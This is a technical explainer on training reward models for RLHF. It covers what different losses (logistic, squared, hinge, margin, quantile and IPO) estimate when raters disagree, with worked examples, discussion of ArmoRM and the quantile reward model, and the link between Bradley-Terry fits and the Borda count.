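A reward model can also output a probability for every rating level. Developers train it with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the level the rater chose. The population minimiser is the full distribution of ratings, so the developer, rather than the loss, determines which statistic of that distribution becomes the score.

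Two common choices are the mean and the mode, which is the most likely rating. For response a, the mean is 6 and the mode is 10. The mode can reflect the view of only a minority of raters. If 34% of raters rate a response 10, 33% rate it 1 and 33% rate it 0, its mode is 10 and its median is 1.

If labels can fall between levels, grouping them into bins adds an error that more data won't remove. For example, a label of 3.67 in a bin from 3 to 4 might be read back as 3.5. Five-point ratings avoid this error if each point has its own category, but averages of several ratings don't. Ayoub and colleagues propose a version of cross-entropy loss that also uses the exact label within the bin, and prove that it recovers the mean. In the pendulum experiment, their loss was more sensitive than log-loss to the number and spacing of the bins.

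The choice between mean and mode also arises when a language model is the judge. Developers often prompt the model to rate a response, then record the number it writes. The model computes a probability for each number it could write, so recording the most likely one means taking the mode. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mode with the probability-weighted mean, using four language models on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of responses with human preferences. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

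They also tried the median, the 1% quantile and a risk-averse mean, which is the mean minus a measure of how far the distribution extends below it. The table gives each method's accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent, when the judge rated each response separately without reasoning first. A tie counts as half correct.

| Score taken from the distribution | GPT-4o, 9-point scale | GPT-4o, 99-point scale | Llama-3.1-8B, 9-point scale | Llama-3.1-8B, 99-point scale |
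|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0 | 81.7 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Median | 84.6 | 85.2 | 73.6 | 76.5 |
| 1% quantile | 84.3 | 86.4 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| Mean | 88.0 | 86.7 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Risk-averse mean | 88.4 | 86.7 | 79.9 | 79.7 |

Most of the accuracy gap comes from ties. On the 9-point scale, the mode was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. In about 70% of those pairs, the mean was still higher for the better response. When the mode, median or 1% quantile didn't produce a tie, it was about as accurate as the mean. On a 99-point scale, the median and the 1% quantile tied less often and were nearly as accurate as the mean.

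Asking the judge to reason before rating concentrated its ratings around one number, so the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings on RewardBench fell from 10% of the scale to 4%. When Wang, Zhang and Choi removed the reasoning, accuracy on RewardBench rose by an average of 6.5 points using the mean rating and 1.4 points using the mode.

These results support using the mean of an AI judge's ratings, because it can differ between responses that have the same mode. They don't show that the mean is the right way to summarize ratings from people who disagree, because RewardBench has a single correct answer for each pair and the accuracy figures for MT-Bench use only pairs on which the human judges were unanimous. The AI judge's probabilities also describe its uncertainty about which number to write, which may have little to do with how human ratings vary.

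### Regression reward models in use

Reward models trained on ratings usually predict several attributes at once. Annotators rated the responses in HelpSteer2 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues gave their reward models one output for each of these five attributes and trained them with squared loss. The dataset has only 10,681 prompts with two responses each, but a model with 70 billion parameters scored 88.8% on RewardBench, and one with 340 billion scored 92.0%, the highest result at the time. NVIDIA released the larger model as *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, for generating synthetic data and for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

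Each output estimates the mean of the filtered ratings for one attribute, and a weighted sum of the outputs gives a single score. The score is easy to interpret because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means. If every rater's overall opinion were 0.7 times their helpfulness rating plus 0.3 times their correctness rating, applying the same weights to the two outputs would estimate the mean overall opinion.

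In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made the weights depend on the prompt. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 attributes from eight datasets. They used ratings because converting them to choices would lose the strength of each preference. They froze an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had been trained on comparisons, and fitted only a linear layer on top with squared loss. A small gating network then takes the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one, so safety can count for more when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer than when it is a request for help with maths.

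Most of the attributes were strongly correlated with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, chosen to make the correlation zero on a reference dataset. They then trained the gating network on comparisons with logistic loss, keeping everything else frozen. The final score is therefore a weighted average of estimated mean ratings, with weights fitted to comparisons, and not the mean of any rating that a person gave.

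ArmoRM scored 90.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for the model it was built on. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of squared loss, because ArmoRM also had more data and a gating network. GPT-4 produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, ArmoRM's largest source of ratings, so the mean rating that ArmoRM estimates partly reflects GPT-4's judgments.

Researchers still use ArmoRM. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes training a small language model on pairs of ArmoRM's outputs and testing it on five outputs, three of them absent from training. *reward-lens* (2026) compares the internal workings of ArmoRM with those of Skywork, a reward model with a single output. The two responses in a pair differed in score by an average of 4 to 10 units for Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Swapping one model for the other without adjusting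 β would make the KL penalty roughly a hundred times stronger or weaker relative to the reward.

### The Quantile Reward Model

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) keeps ArmoRM's overall design but replaces the mean of each attribute with a set of quantiles. Its Quantile Reward Model (QRM) uses the same kind of frozen 8-billion-parameter model, already trained on comparisons, and the same 19 attributes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For each attribute, Dorka fitted 19 linear layers with quantile loss, one for each level from 5% to 95% in steps of 5%. This gave 361 regressions, each using at most 60,000 ratings. Because the large model stays frozen, he could compute its internal features once and reuse them for every regression.

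A gating network then produces a weight g_m for each attribute m, and the model combines the attributes one level at a time:

Q(τ) = Σ g_m · Q_m(τ)

The 5% quantile of the overall reward, for example, is the weighted sum of the 19 attributes' 5% quantiles. Dorka trained the gating network on comparisons with logistic loss, using the expected value of the combined distribution as each response's score.

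On RewardBench, QRM scored slightly higher than ArmoRM. Dorka lists 83.6% for the underlying Bradley-Terry model, but that figure includes a fifth test category that the QRM and ArmoRM scores exclude. The following comparison averages the same four categories for all three models.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
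| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| QRM | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 | 91.2 |

Dorka suspects that QRM did better because conflicting annotations affect it less. A gain of 0.4 points is weak evidence for this. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so a score near 91% has a standard error of about half a point, although the difference between two models tested on the same pairs may be estimated more precisely. QRM was also slightly worse on safety, and its regressions used different regularisation and less data.

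On the benchmark, QRM scored each response by the expected value of the distribution, so the benchmark didn't test a different statistic either. For response a, the quantiles from 5% to 40% are 0 and those from 45% to 95% are 10. Their average is 5.8, close to the mean of 6. On this benchmark, QRM was in effect another way to estimate a weighted average of mean ratings.

Dorka sees the main benefit in uses that need the rest of the distribution. He trained two chatbots with reinforcement learning from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, using prompts from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. One received the expected reward. The other received a risk-averse utility,

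E[−e^(−λr)]

where r is the reward and a larger λ gives more weight to low values. Suppose one response gets 0.5 from everyone, and another gets 0 from half of the raters and 1 from the other half. Both have a mean of 0.5. With λ = 2, the utility of the first is −0.37 and the utility of the second is −0.57, which is equivalent to a certain reward of only 0.28.

By the end of training, the risk-averse chatbot had higher estimated reward quantiles at every level from 5% to 25% and about the same expected reward. Dorka concludes that it produces fewer extremely bad responses.

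### Testing the claims for QRM

QRM adds the attributes' weighted quantiles at each level, which gives the quantiles of the overall rating only if the attributes rise and fall together, so that the rater who gives the lowest rating for helpfulness also gives the lowest for safety. Suppose half of the raters give a response 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, the other half do the reverse, and both attributes have a weight of one half. Every rater's overall rating is 0.5, but each attribute's 25% quantile is 0, so QRM would report 0 as the 25% quantile of the overall rating. If the two ratings were independent, a quarter of raters would have an overall rating of 0, but the combined quantiles would imply that half do.

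The attributes' ratings don't all seem to rise and fall together. In the original HelpSteer dataset, which supplied five of QRM's attributes, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness but only 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity. This is only indirect evidence, because these correlations are across different responses, whereas the formula depends on how ratings vary for a single response.

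The error doesn't affect the expected value, because means add up however the attributes are related, so the RewardBench result stands. With non-negative weights, the error can only make the risk-averse utility too low, because assuming that attributes move together gives the most spread-out total that the individual distributions allow. The error is largest when raters who dislike one aspect of a response like another, and it can cause such a response to rank below one that is actually worse.

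Dorka also describes the combined result as a mixture distribution, which would require a different calculation. Suppose everyone rates a response 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, and the two attributes have equal weight. A mixture would put half the probability at 0 and half at 1, whereas adding the weighted quantiles gives 0.5 at every level. The formula can therefore hide a conflict between attributes that a mixture would show as two peaks.

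When the same person rates every attribute and the weights are fixed in advance, developers can avoid these problems by computing each rater's overall rating first, then applying quantile loss to the totals. They could estimate Dorka's utility, the mean of −e^(−λr), without quantiles by using squared loss on the transformed totals. QRM can't compute each rater's total because its attributes come from different datasets and its weights change with the prompt.

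Ten of the 19 attributes come from HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave the ratings. With one rating per response, the linear layers have to infer the spread of ratings from different responses that the frozen model represents similarly. Some of that spread may reflect disagreement between annotators, but some will reflect real differences in quality that the layers can't detect. Dorka leaves training on several conflicting ratings of the same response to future work.

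In the experiment with the two chatbots, QRM both supplied the reward and measured the result, which is a separate weakness. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can raise QRM's estimates of the low quantiles without lowering its estimate of the mean. If the chatbot had learned to exploit errors in those estimates, the results would have looked just as good. Testing the claim about bad responses would require ratings of both chatbots' samples from people, or at least from a reward model trained on other data.

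Wang, Zhang and Choi later tested a risk-averse mean for AI judges, which serves a similar purpose to Dorka's utility. On the 9-point scale, it predicted the labelled preferences in RewardBench more accurately than the ordinary mean, by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison with Dorka's work is limited, because they cite QRM but exclude trained distributional reward models from their study, and they didn't use either mean to train a chatbot.

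## Training on comparisons with logistic loss and its variants

In a comparison, the label is 1 if a rater prefers the first response of a pair and 0 if they prefer the second. If p is the share of raters who prefer the first, logistic loss makes the model's predicted probability match p, and the difference between the two scores is then the log-odds of p. Developers use several variants of this loss, most of which change what the difference estimates.

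### From the share of raters to a score difference

Suppose the model predicts that a rater will choose the first response with probability q. The loss is −log q when the rater does so and −log(1 − q) when they don't, so the expected loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at q = p. The same log-loss gives the mean when the labels are ratings between 0 and 1. Here it gives a probability because the mean of the label is a probability.

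The model computes q as σ(D), where D is the first score minus the second. Solving σ(D) = p gives

D = log(p / (1 − p))

In the running example, 90% of raters prefer b to c, so p = 0.9 and D is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1 = 9, about 2.2. A reward model trained on that pair alone would score b about 2.2 higher than c.

Log-odds change faster near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the probability scale. Raising a response's support against a fixed alternative from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the score difference, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 2.4 and brings the difference to 4.6. The difference grows without limit as support approaches 100%. Reinforcement learning trades the score against the KL penalty, so it rewards the second increase about six times as much as the first.

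Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add up across pairs. If 90% of raters prefer response A to B and 90% prefer B to C, A must score 4.4 above C, which implies that 98.8% of raters prefer A to C (odds of 81 to 1). Real raters may not follow this pattern, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies how one training method is limited when they don't.

### What the scores mean

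Only differences between scores for the same prompt affect the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels in each difference, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. Comparisons therefore can't determine whether the responses to a prompt should score around 2 or around −20. A response that scores 3 may be worse than one that scores 1 for a different prompt, and applying σ to a single score doesn't give the probability that the response is good.

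The constant doesn't affect best-of-n, which only compares responses to one prompt, but it matters if a developer filters training data by keeping every response above a fixed score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report that their best comparison-trained model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.65. A response scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. The models trained on ratings usually gave scores within the labels' range of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so the paper recommends those models for filtering by an absolute threshold.

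Comparisons determine the scale of the scores, but that scale reflects how much raters agree. If raters flip a coin for 20% of their choices, a response with 90% support wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of comparisons, and its lead in score falls from 2.2 to 1.5 even though nobody's opinion has changed.

A score difference also doesn't have to resemble a difference in mean ratings. In the running example, the mean worth of a exceeds that of b by 3.2, and b's exceeds c's by only 0.8. If a developer trained a separate model on each pair, a would score 0.4 higher than b, because 60% of raters prefer it, and b would score 2.2 higher than c. The score difference is larger for b and c, despite their smaller difference in mean worth, because more raters agree on which of the two they prefer.

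### Squared, absolute and hinge loss on the same labels

Like logistic loss, expected squared loss on these labels is minimized by predicting p, so the score difference D is still the log-odds if the model computes its prediction as σ(D). However, squared loss has a much smaller gradient when the model is confidently wrong. If the model gives a probability of 0.01 to the choice that the rater made, the gradient with respect to D has magnitude 0.99 under logistic loss and only about 0.02 under squared loss. Squared loss therefore corrects such mistakes more slowly, but wrong labels also have less influence on the model.

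Absolute loss picks out the median of the label. Its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

which is a straight line in q. If p is above one half, the line slopes down and the best prediction is 1. If p is below one half, the best prediction is 0. The median of a 0-or-1 label is thus the majority's choice, and a model trained this way would make the same prediction for a majority of 51% as for one of 99%.

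Hinge loss applies directly to the score difference D and equals max(0, 1 − D) when the rater chooses the first response and max(0, 1 + D) when they choose the second. Between −1 and 1, the expected loss is 1 + (1 − 2p)D, so the best difference is 1 for any majority in favour of the first response and −1 for any majority against it. Like absolute loss, hinge loss therefore recovers which response has the majority but not its size. SLiC, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses this loss (Tang, 2024).

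### Margins and strength weights

Raters can also say how much better the preferred response is. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* called it slightly better, better or much better, which Wang and colleagues coded as 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary logistic loss ignores this number. One way to use it is to subtract it inside the loss as a margin m:

−log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response − m)

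Meta introduced this loss for its Llama 2 models and dropped the margin for Llama 3, after its benefit diminished with scale. If a share p of raters prefers the first response and the margin is the same for everyone, the expected loss is lowest when

p · σ(m − D) = (1 − p) · σ(m + D)

When the margin m is 0, the solution for the score difference D is the log-odds of p, the share of raters who prefer the response. At p = 0.9, a margin of 1 raises D from 2.2 to about 3.1, and a margin of 3 raises it to about 5.1. D then depends on both the share of raters and the margin the developer chose. An auditor who applied σ to a difference of 3.1 would get 96% support, when the true figure is 90%.

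Another way to use the stated strength is to multiply the loss by it. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer one response, with a weight of 1, and 40% strongly prefer the other, with a weight of 3. The fitted probability for the majority's response is

(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) = 1/3

The score difference is −0.7, so the order reverses. Weighting makes strong preferences count for more, as a mean rating does, but the result depends on the weights the developer assigns to the answers. If "much better" had a weight below 1.5, the majority's response would still score higher.

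Margins affect the result less than weights do for the same raters. With a margin of 1 for the majority's choices and 3 for the minority's, D is 0.40, almost the same as the 0.41 from ordinary logistic loss. Under a margin loss, the gradient from a single choice with respect to D never exceeds 1 in size, so a strong preference can't outweigh several weak ones. With these margins, a minority that answers "much better" overrules a majority that answers "slightly better" only if the majority is below about 57%, compared with 75% under weights.

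These calculations assume that each rater's choice enters the loss separately. Wang and colleagues instead gave each pair one label, the rounded average of its three most similar annotations. If three of five annotators slightly prefer one response and two strongly prefer the other, the label is a slight preference for the majority's response. Wang and colleagues' weights therefore make some pairs count more than others, but they don't let a minority with strong preferences overrule the majority on the same pair.

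With these merged labels, the model trained with the weighted loss scored 92.7% on RewardBench, and the models trained with ordinary logistic loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5%. When Wang and colleagues started from a model already trained on helpfulness ratings, the scores were 93.7% with the weighted loss, 93.0% with the margin loss and 92.7% with ordinary logistic loss. For each loss, they reported the best RewardBench score among several checkpoints, so differences of about a point are modest evidence.

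They suggest that the margin loss did worse because it penalises some correct predictions heavily. If annotators rate a response "much better" and the model scores it 1 point higher than the other response, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. If the model scores it 3 points lower, the margin loss is 6.0 and the weighted loss is 9.1. They also expect fewer annotation errors among strong preferences. If so, weighting them more heavily would reduce the influence of errors.

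### Ties

Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to look closely at small differences, so they did not allow ties. Annotators had to choose one response or say that neither was valid. The guidelines required them to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses. If everyone follows this rule, the shorter response wins 100% of those comparisons, just as a correct answer does against a wrong one. Without labels for the strength of each preference, both cases would have the same log-odds.

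If raters can report ties, developers have to decide how to count them. Suppose 45% of raters prefer the first response, 5% prefer the second and 50% see no difference. Dropping the ties leaves 90% support for the first response and a reward difference of 2.2. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives 70% support and a reward difference of 0.85. The first method estimates the preference of people who have one, while the second also reflects how many people are indifferent. Forcing raters to choose gives the same expected result as splitting ties if indifferent raters choose at random.

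A model can also give ties their own probability. In one such model, the first response wins with probability σ(D − η), the second wins with probability σ(−D − η), and the remaining probability goes to a tie. A larger η makes ties more common. For the raters above, D is about 1.4 and η is about 1.6.

When a rater picks the first response, the loss is −log σ(D − η), which is the margin loss with m = η. Training with a constant margin is therefore equivalent to fitting this tie model to data without ties. The model still assigns some probability to ties, and the score differences have to be larger to compensate.

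### Why one label per pair drives scores apart

So far p has been the share of a whole population, but most datasets have only one label per pair. The observed share is then 0 or 1, so its log-odds are infinite even if the true share is 60%. For a single labelled pair, the loss is −log σ(D), where D is now the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. This loss falls as D rises, from about 0.007 at D = 5 to about 0.00005 at D = 10, but never reaches zero.

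The same thing happens across a whole dataset if the data are separable, meaning that some set of scores ranks the chosen response above the rejected one in every pair. Doubling those scores doubles every difference and lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite set of scores minimizes the loss.

The fitted scores stay finite only if some of the labels conflict. Two raters might disagree about the same pair, or the labels might form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Neither can happen when each prompt has two responses and one label. If one labeler ranks several responses to a prompt, the comparisons taken from that ranking don't conflict either. In both cases, a network flexible enough to fit every pair will keep increasing the score differences for as long as training continues.

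D grows more slowly as training goes on, because the gradient of the loss with respect to D has size 1 − σ(D), which is close to e^(−D) for large D. If training could adjust D directly in small steps proportional to the gradient, going from 5 to 10 would take over 140 times as long as going from 0 to 5. Real networks also pool evidence from similar pairs, which limits how large D gets. If a network can't distinguish ten pairs and nine of their labels favour the same kind of response, the loss is lowest when D is about 2.2 for all ten.

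This limit disappears if training continues until the network can tell those pairs apart. The size of a score difference can then depend on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on how many raters agree. Wang and colleagues trained their comparison models for one pass through the data, because further passes greatly increased the loss on held-out pairs. A score difference of 10 implies odds of about 22,000 to 1, which is hard to justify from their 6,766 training pairs.

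Margins and strength weights don't solve the problem, because the loss still falls whenever D rises. To get a finite difference from a single label, developers have to change the label, add a penalty or use a loss that stops falling once the difference is large enough.

### Soft labels and label smoothing

If several people judge each pair, developers can use the share who chose the first response as a soft label y:

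−y log σ(D) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(D))

If nine of ten raters choose the first response, y is 0.9 and the score difference that minimizes the loss is 2.2. The loss with this soft label equals the average loss over the ten votes, so soft labels don't change the statistic being estimated. Replacing the votes with the majority's choice changes it. When 90% of the population prefers a response, the majority of three random raters prefers it 97.2% of the time, and the score difference rises from 2.2 to 3.5.

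Developers may also derive soft labels from stated strength of preference, for example by coding "slightly better" as 0.75. The score difference D is then the log-odds of the average label, and σ(D) is no longer the share of raters who prefer the response. If every rater says that a response is slightly better, D is 1.1 and σ(D) is 0.75, even though all of them prefer it.

Label smoothing makes hard labels softer without any information about the raters. It replaces 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε, where ε is a small number, and the fitted probability becomes

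ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With label smoothing of ε = 0.1, the target probability is 0.9 when all raters prefer the same response, so no pair needs a reward difference above 2.2. When the true share is 90%, the target is 0.82 and the difference is 1.5. Raters who decided 20% of their choices by coin flip would have the same effect. Smoothing shrinks all differences but keeps the order of the two responses.

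A developer who knows that raters choose the wrong response with probability ε can correct for these errors by changing the prediction instead of the label. The model then predicts (1 − ε)σ(D) + ε(1 − σ(D)). If the observed share is 82% and ε is 0.1, this loss recovers the original difference of 2.2. Smoothing the labels would shrink the difference further, because it adds artificial errors to the real ones. However, correcting the prediction doesn't cap the scores when every pair has a single label.

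Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, keep differences in utility finite by adding a penalty to the loss. Their reward model gives each response a utility score and a confidence score. For each pair, these scores define a distribution over the probability of preference. The difference in utility sets the distribution's mean, and the confidence scores set how narrow it is. The first term of the loss measures how poorly the distribution fits the label. The penalty is λ times the distribution's KL divergence from a uniform distribution over [0, 1].

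For a single label, Hong and colleagues prove that the best mean is (1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ). This is 2/3 when λ = 1, which gives a utility difference of 0.7, and 11/12 when λ = 0.1, which gives a difference of 2.4. If a share p of raters prefers the response, the same calculation gives (λ + p) / (1 + 2λ). Label smoothing with ε = λ / (1 + 2λ) gives the same value, although their model also estimates how certain each prediction should be. The penalty weakens as the model receives more example comparisons in its input.

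Hong and colleagues describe this result as a guarantee against over-optimisation, by which they mean fitted preference probabilities converging to 1. The theorem does rule this out at the best solution for a training pair. For a trained chatbot, the over-optimisation that matters is best-of-n or reinforcement learning finding responses that score higher than they should, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

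### Squared loss in identity preference optimisation

Some methods apply these losses to the language model itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the solution to the KL-penalised objective, for which Zhao gives a proof. For each prompt, the best model π produces response y with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Taking logarithms shows that the score r equals β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so DPO can replace the score with the remaining expression and train the language model with logistic loss.

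Let ρ be log(π/π_ref) for the first response minus the same quantity for the second. DPO's expected loss is lowest when βρ equals the log-odds of p. At p = 0.9 and β = 0.1, ρ is about 22, so training would multiply the odds of producing the first response rather than the second by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. If support is unanimous, ρ grows without limit for any positive β, and the KL penalty no longer keeps the model near its starting point.

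Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues observe in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on two approximations. It replaces preferences between pairs with a score for each response, and it assumes that the reward model will generalise to responses unlike its training data. DPO avoids the second approximation but keeps the first.

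Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a more general objective, which maximises the average of some function Ψ of the probability of preference, minus a KL penalty. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this gives the usual objective. In identity preference optimisation (IPO), Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, so training maximises the average probability of preference, minus the KL penalty. They prove performance guarantees for IPO and report that it does better than DPO on some illustrative examples.

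IPO's loss is squared. In Tang's notation, it is (ρ − 1)² when the rater chooses the first response, and by symmetry (ρ + 1)² when they choose the second. The expected loss is

p(ρ − 1)² + (1 − p)(ρ + 1)²

which is lowest at ρ = 2p − 1. This is the share of raters who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second. It is 0.8 at p = 0.9 and 1 when everyone agrees. Developers can change the target from 1 to another value to let the model move further from its starting point.

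A reward model can use the same loss with its score difference D in place of ρ. The D that minimizes this loss differs from the one that minimizes squared loss on σ(D), which is the log-odds, because the two losses use different link functions. The table shows the D that minimizes each loss when a given share of raters prefers the first response.

| Loss | 60% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
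| Logistic | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | No limit |
| Logistic with a margin of 1 | 0.73 | 3.10 | 5.59 | No limit |
| Logistic with labels smoothed by 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.52 | 2.11 | 2.20 |
| Squared, on σ(D) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | No limit |
| Absolute, on σ(D) | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared, on D | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 |

If each pair has only one label, a model that fits every pair learns the reward difference in the last column, whatever the true share is. Under IPO's loss, that difference is 1 whether 60% or 100% of people would have preferred the chosen response. The difference is finite, but the model still needs repeated labels or pooling across similar pairs to estimate the share.

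## What logistic loss estimates when raters disagree

When raters disagree, a reward model that scores more than two responses may be unable to match the log-odds of preference for every pair. In the running example, 60% of raters prefer a to b and 90% prefer b to c. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 93% would then prefer a to c, but only 60% do. Logistic loss spreads the error over all three pairs, and the resulting scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule.

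### Hidden context in comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the worth of response a in hidden context z as u(a, z). For each comparison, z takes a random value, and the rater picks the response with the higher u for that z. If the two responses have equal u, the rater picks either with probability one half. The training data reveal only p(a, b), the probability over random z that the rater picks a over b.

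In the running example, z is the rater's group. In HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset that combines comparisons judged for helpfulness with others judged for harmlessness, z is the set of instructions the rater followed. z can also be a random error in the rater's estimate of each response.

The theory treats all sources of disagreement alike, so its conclusions are the same whether a 60–40 split comes from two groups with opposite tastes or from raters who all waver. The cause still matters to a developer, who may want to average out errors but not a minority's needs. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the sources of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and finds that most disagreements come from factors such as unclear tasks or the style of the responses, which is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption of simple noise. But *RLHF May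 Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations reflect only a weak preference, or none at all, so developers can't assume that every split is a conflict of values.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose that raters compare every pair of responses equally often, that data are unlimited, and that the model can give each response any score s. Raising the score of response a slightly changes the expected loss in proportion to the sum, over the other responses c, of σ(s(a) − s(c)) − p(a, c). At the minimum this sum is zero, so

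Σ σ(s(a) − s(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

The left side adds up the model's predicted win rates for a, and the right side adds up the actual ones. Logistic loss therefore makes a's average predicted win rate correct, but the individual predictions can still be wrong.

If we add a comparison of a with itself to both sides, counted as one half, the left side becomes f(s(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − s(c)) over all responses c. Each response is now compared with the same set of responses, so f is the same function for all of them, and it always increases with t. A response with a higher average win rate therefore has a higher score, and vice versa. The average win rate is the Borda count, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count.

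*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this short proof and traces the equation behind it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered the equation. These early versions assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true, but Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the result to raters with hidden context, for whom the model is usually false. Their theorem also covers training with a penalty on the squares of the scores, which keeps the scores finite when raters are unanimous. The penalty adds a multiple of t to f(t), and f still increases.

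### The fit for the three responses

With self-comparisons included, the Borda counts of a, b and c are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33. The earlier figures of 60%, 65% and 25% leave out self-comparisons, which doesn't affect the order. So b has the highest score, although a has a higher mean worth and 60% of raters prefer a to b.

Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the score of b to 0. The fitted scores are then about −0.15 for a and −1.17 for c, and they imply the following preferences:

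| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% | 46% |
| a against c | 60% | 74% |
| b against c | 90% | 76% |

Every prediction is wrong by 14 points. Each of the three responses appears in two pairs, and its average is right only if its errors in those pairs cancel, so all three errors have the same size.

The score difference between a and b therefore estimates neither the difference in mean worth nor the log-odds of preference, and it has the wrong sign for both. The mean worth of a is 3.2 higher than that of b, and b beats a 40% of the time, but the model predicts that b wins 54% of the time. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only make these wrong estimates more precise.

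Reinforcement learning can magnify such a small gap. With β = 0.1, maximising the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of producing b rather than a by more than four, even though most raters prefer a.

One argument for this ranking is that response b is every rater's first or second choice, while a is the last choice of 40% of raters. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring widely acceptable responses over strongly supported ones. They also report the standard criticism that such a rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

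Replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems do this, and that training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Response a wins two, b wins one and c wins none, so this rule would put a first.

In other cases the fitted scores reflect none of the majority preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three raters and three responses. The first rater ranks them 3, 1, 2, the second ranks them 2, 3, 1, and the third ranks them 1, 2, 3. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds of the raters prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. All three responses have the same Borda count, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives them equal scores and predicts an even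 split for every pair.

### When the order matches the mean

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores do have the same order as the means if hidden context affects every response in the same way. A response's deviation is the difference between its worth to a random rater and its mean worth. The theorem requires these deviations to be independent across responses and identically distributed. It also requires that the difference between two deviations can be arbitrarily close to zero, a mild condition that normal and uniform distributions meet.

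To see why this is enough, suppose a has a higher mean than b. The deviations have the same distribution, so a beats b more than half the time. a also wins against any third response at least as often as b does, because its worth has the same distribution around a higher mean. Its Borda count is therefore higher.

The running example violates the condition badly. Response a is worth 4 more than its mean to 60% of raters and 6 less to the rest, while c is worth the same to every rater. Even when most raters agree with the means about every pair, the scores can rank the responses differently. Here the means rank a first, b second and c third, and a majority supports that order in all three comparisons, but b still gets the highest score.

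The condition is plausible when disagreement is mostly error and the responses are about equally hard to judge. It is less plausible when some responses are controversial and others aren't, which is when developers most need to know whose preferences the score reflects. Even when the condition holds, only the order matches, not the sizes of the differences.

A second result explains what happens to strong preferences. For each rater, replace the worth of every response with its percentile among all the responses, counting a tie as half. The Borda count of a response is the average of its percentiles across raters:

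BC(a) = E[F_z(u(a, z))]

where F_z turns worth into a percentile for a rater with hidden context z. The mean is the average of u(a, z) itself, so the two statistics differ only in this conversion.

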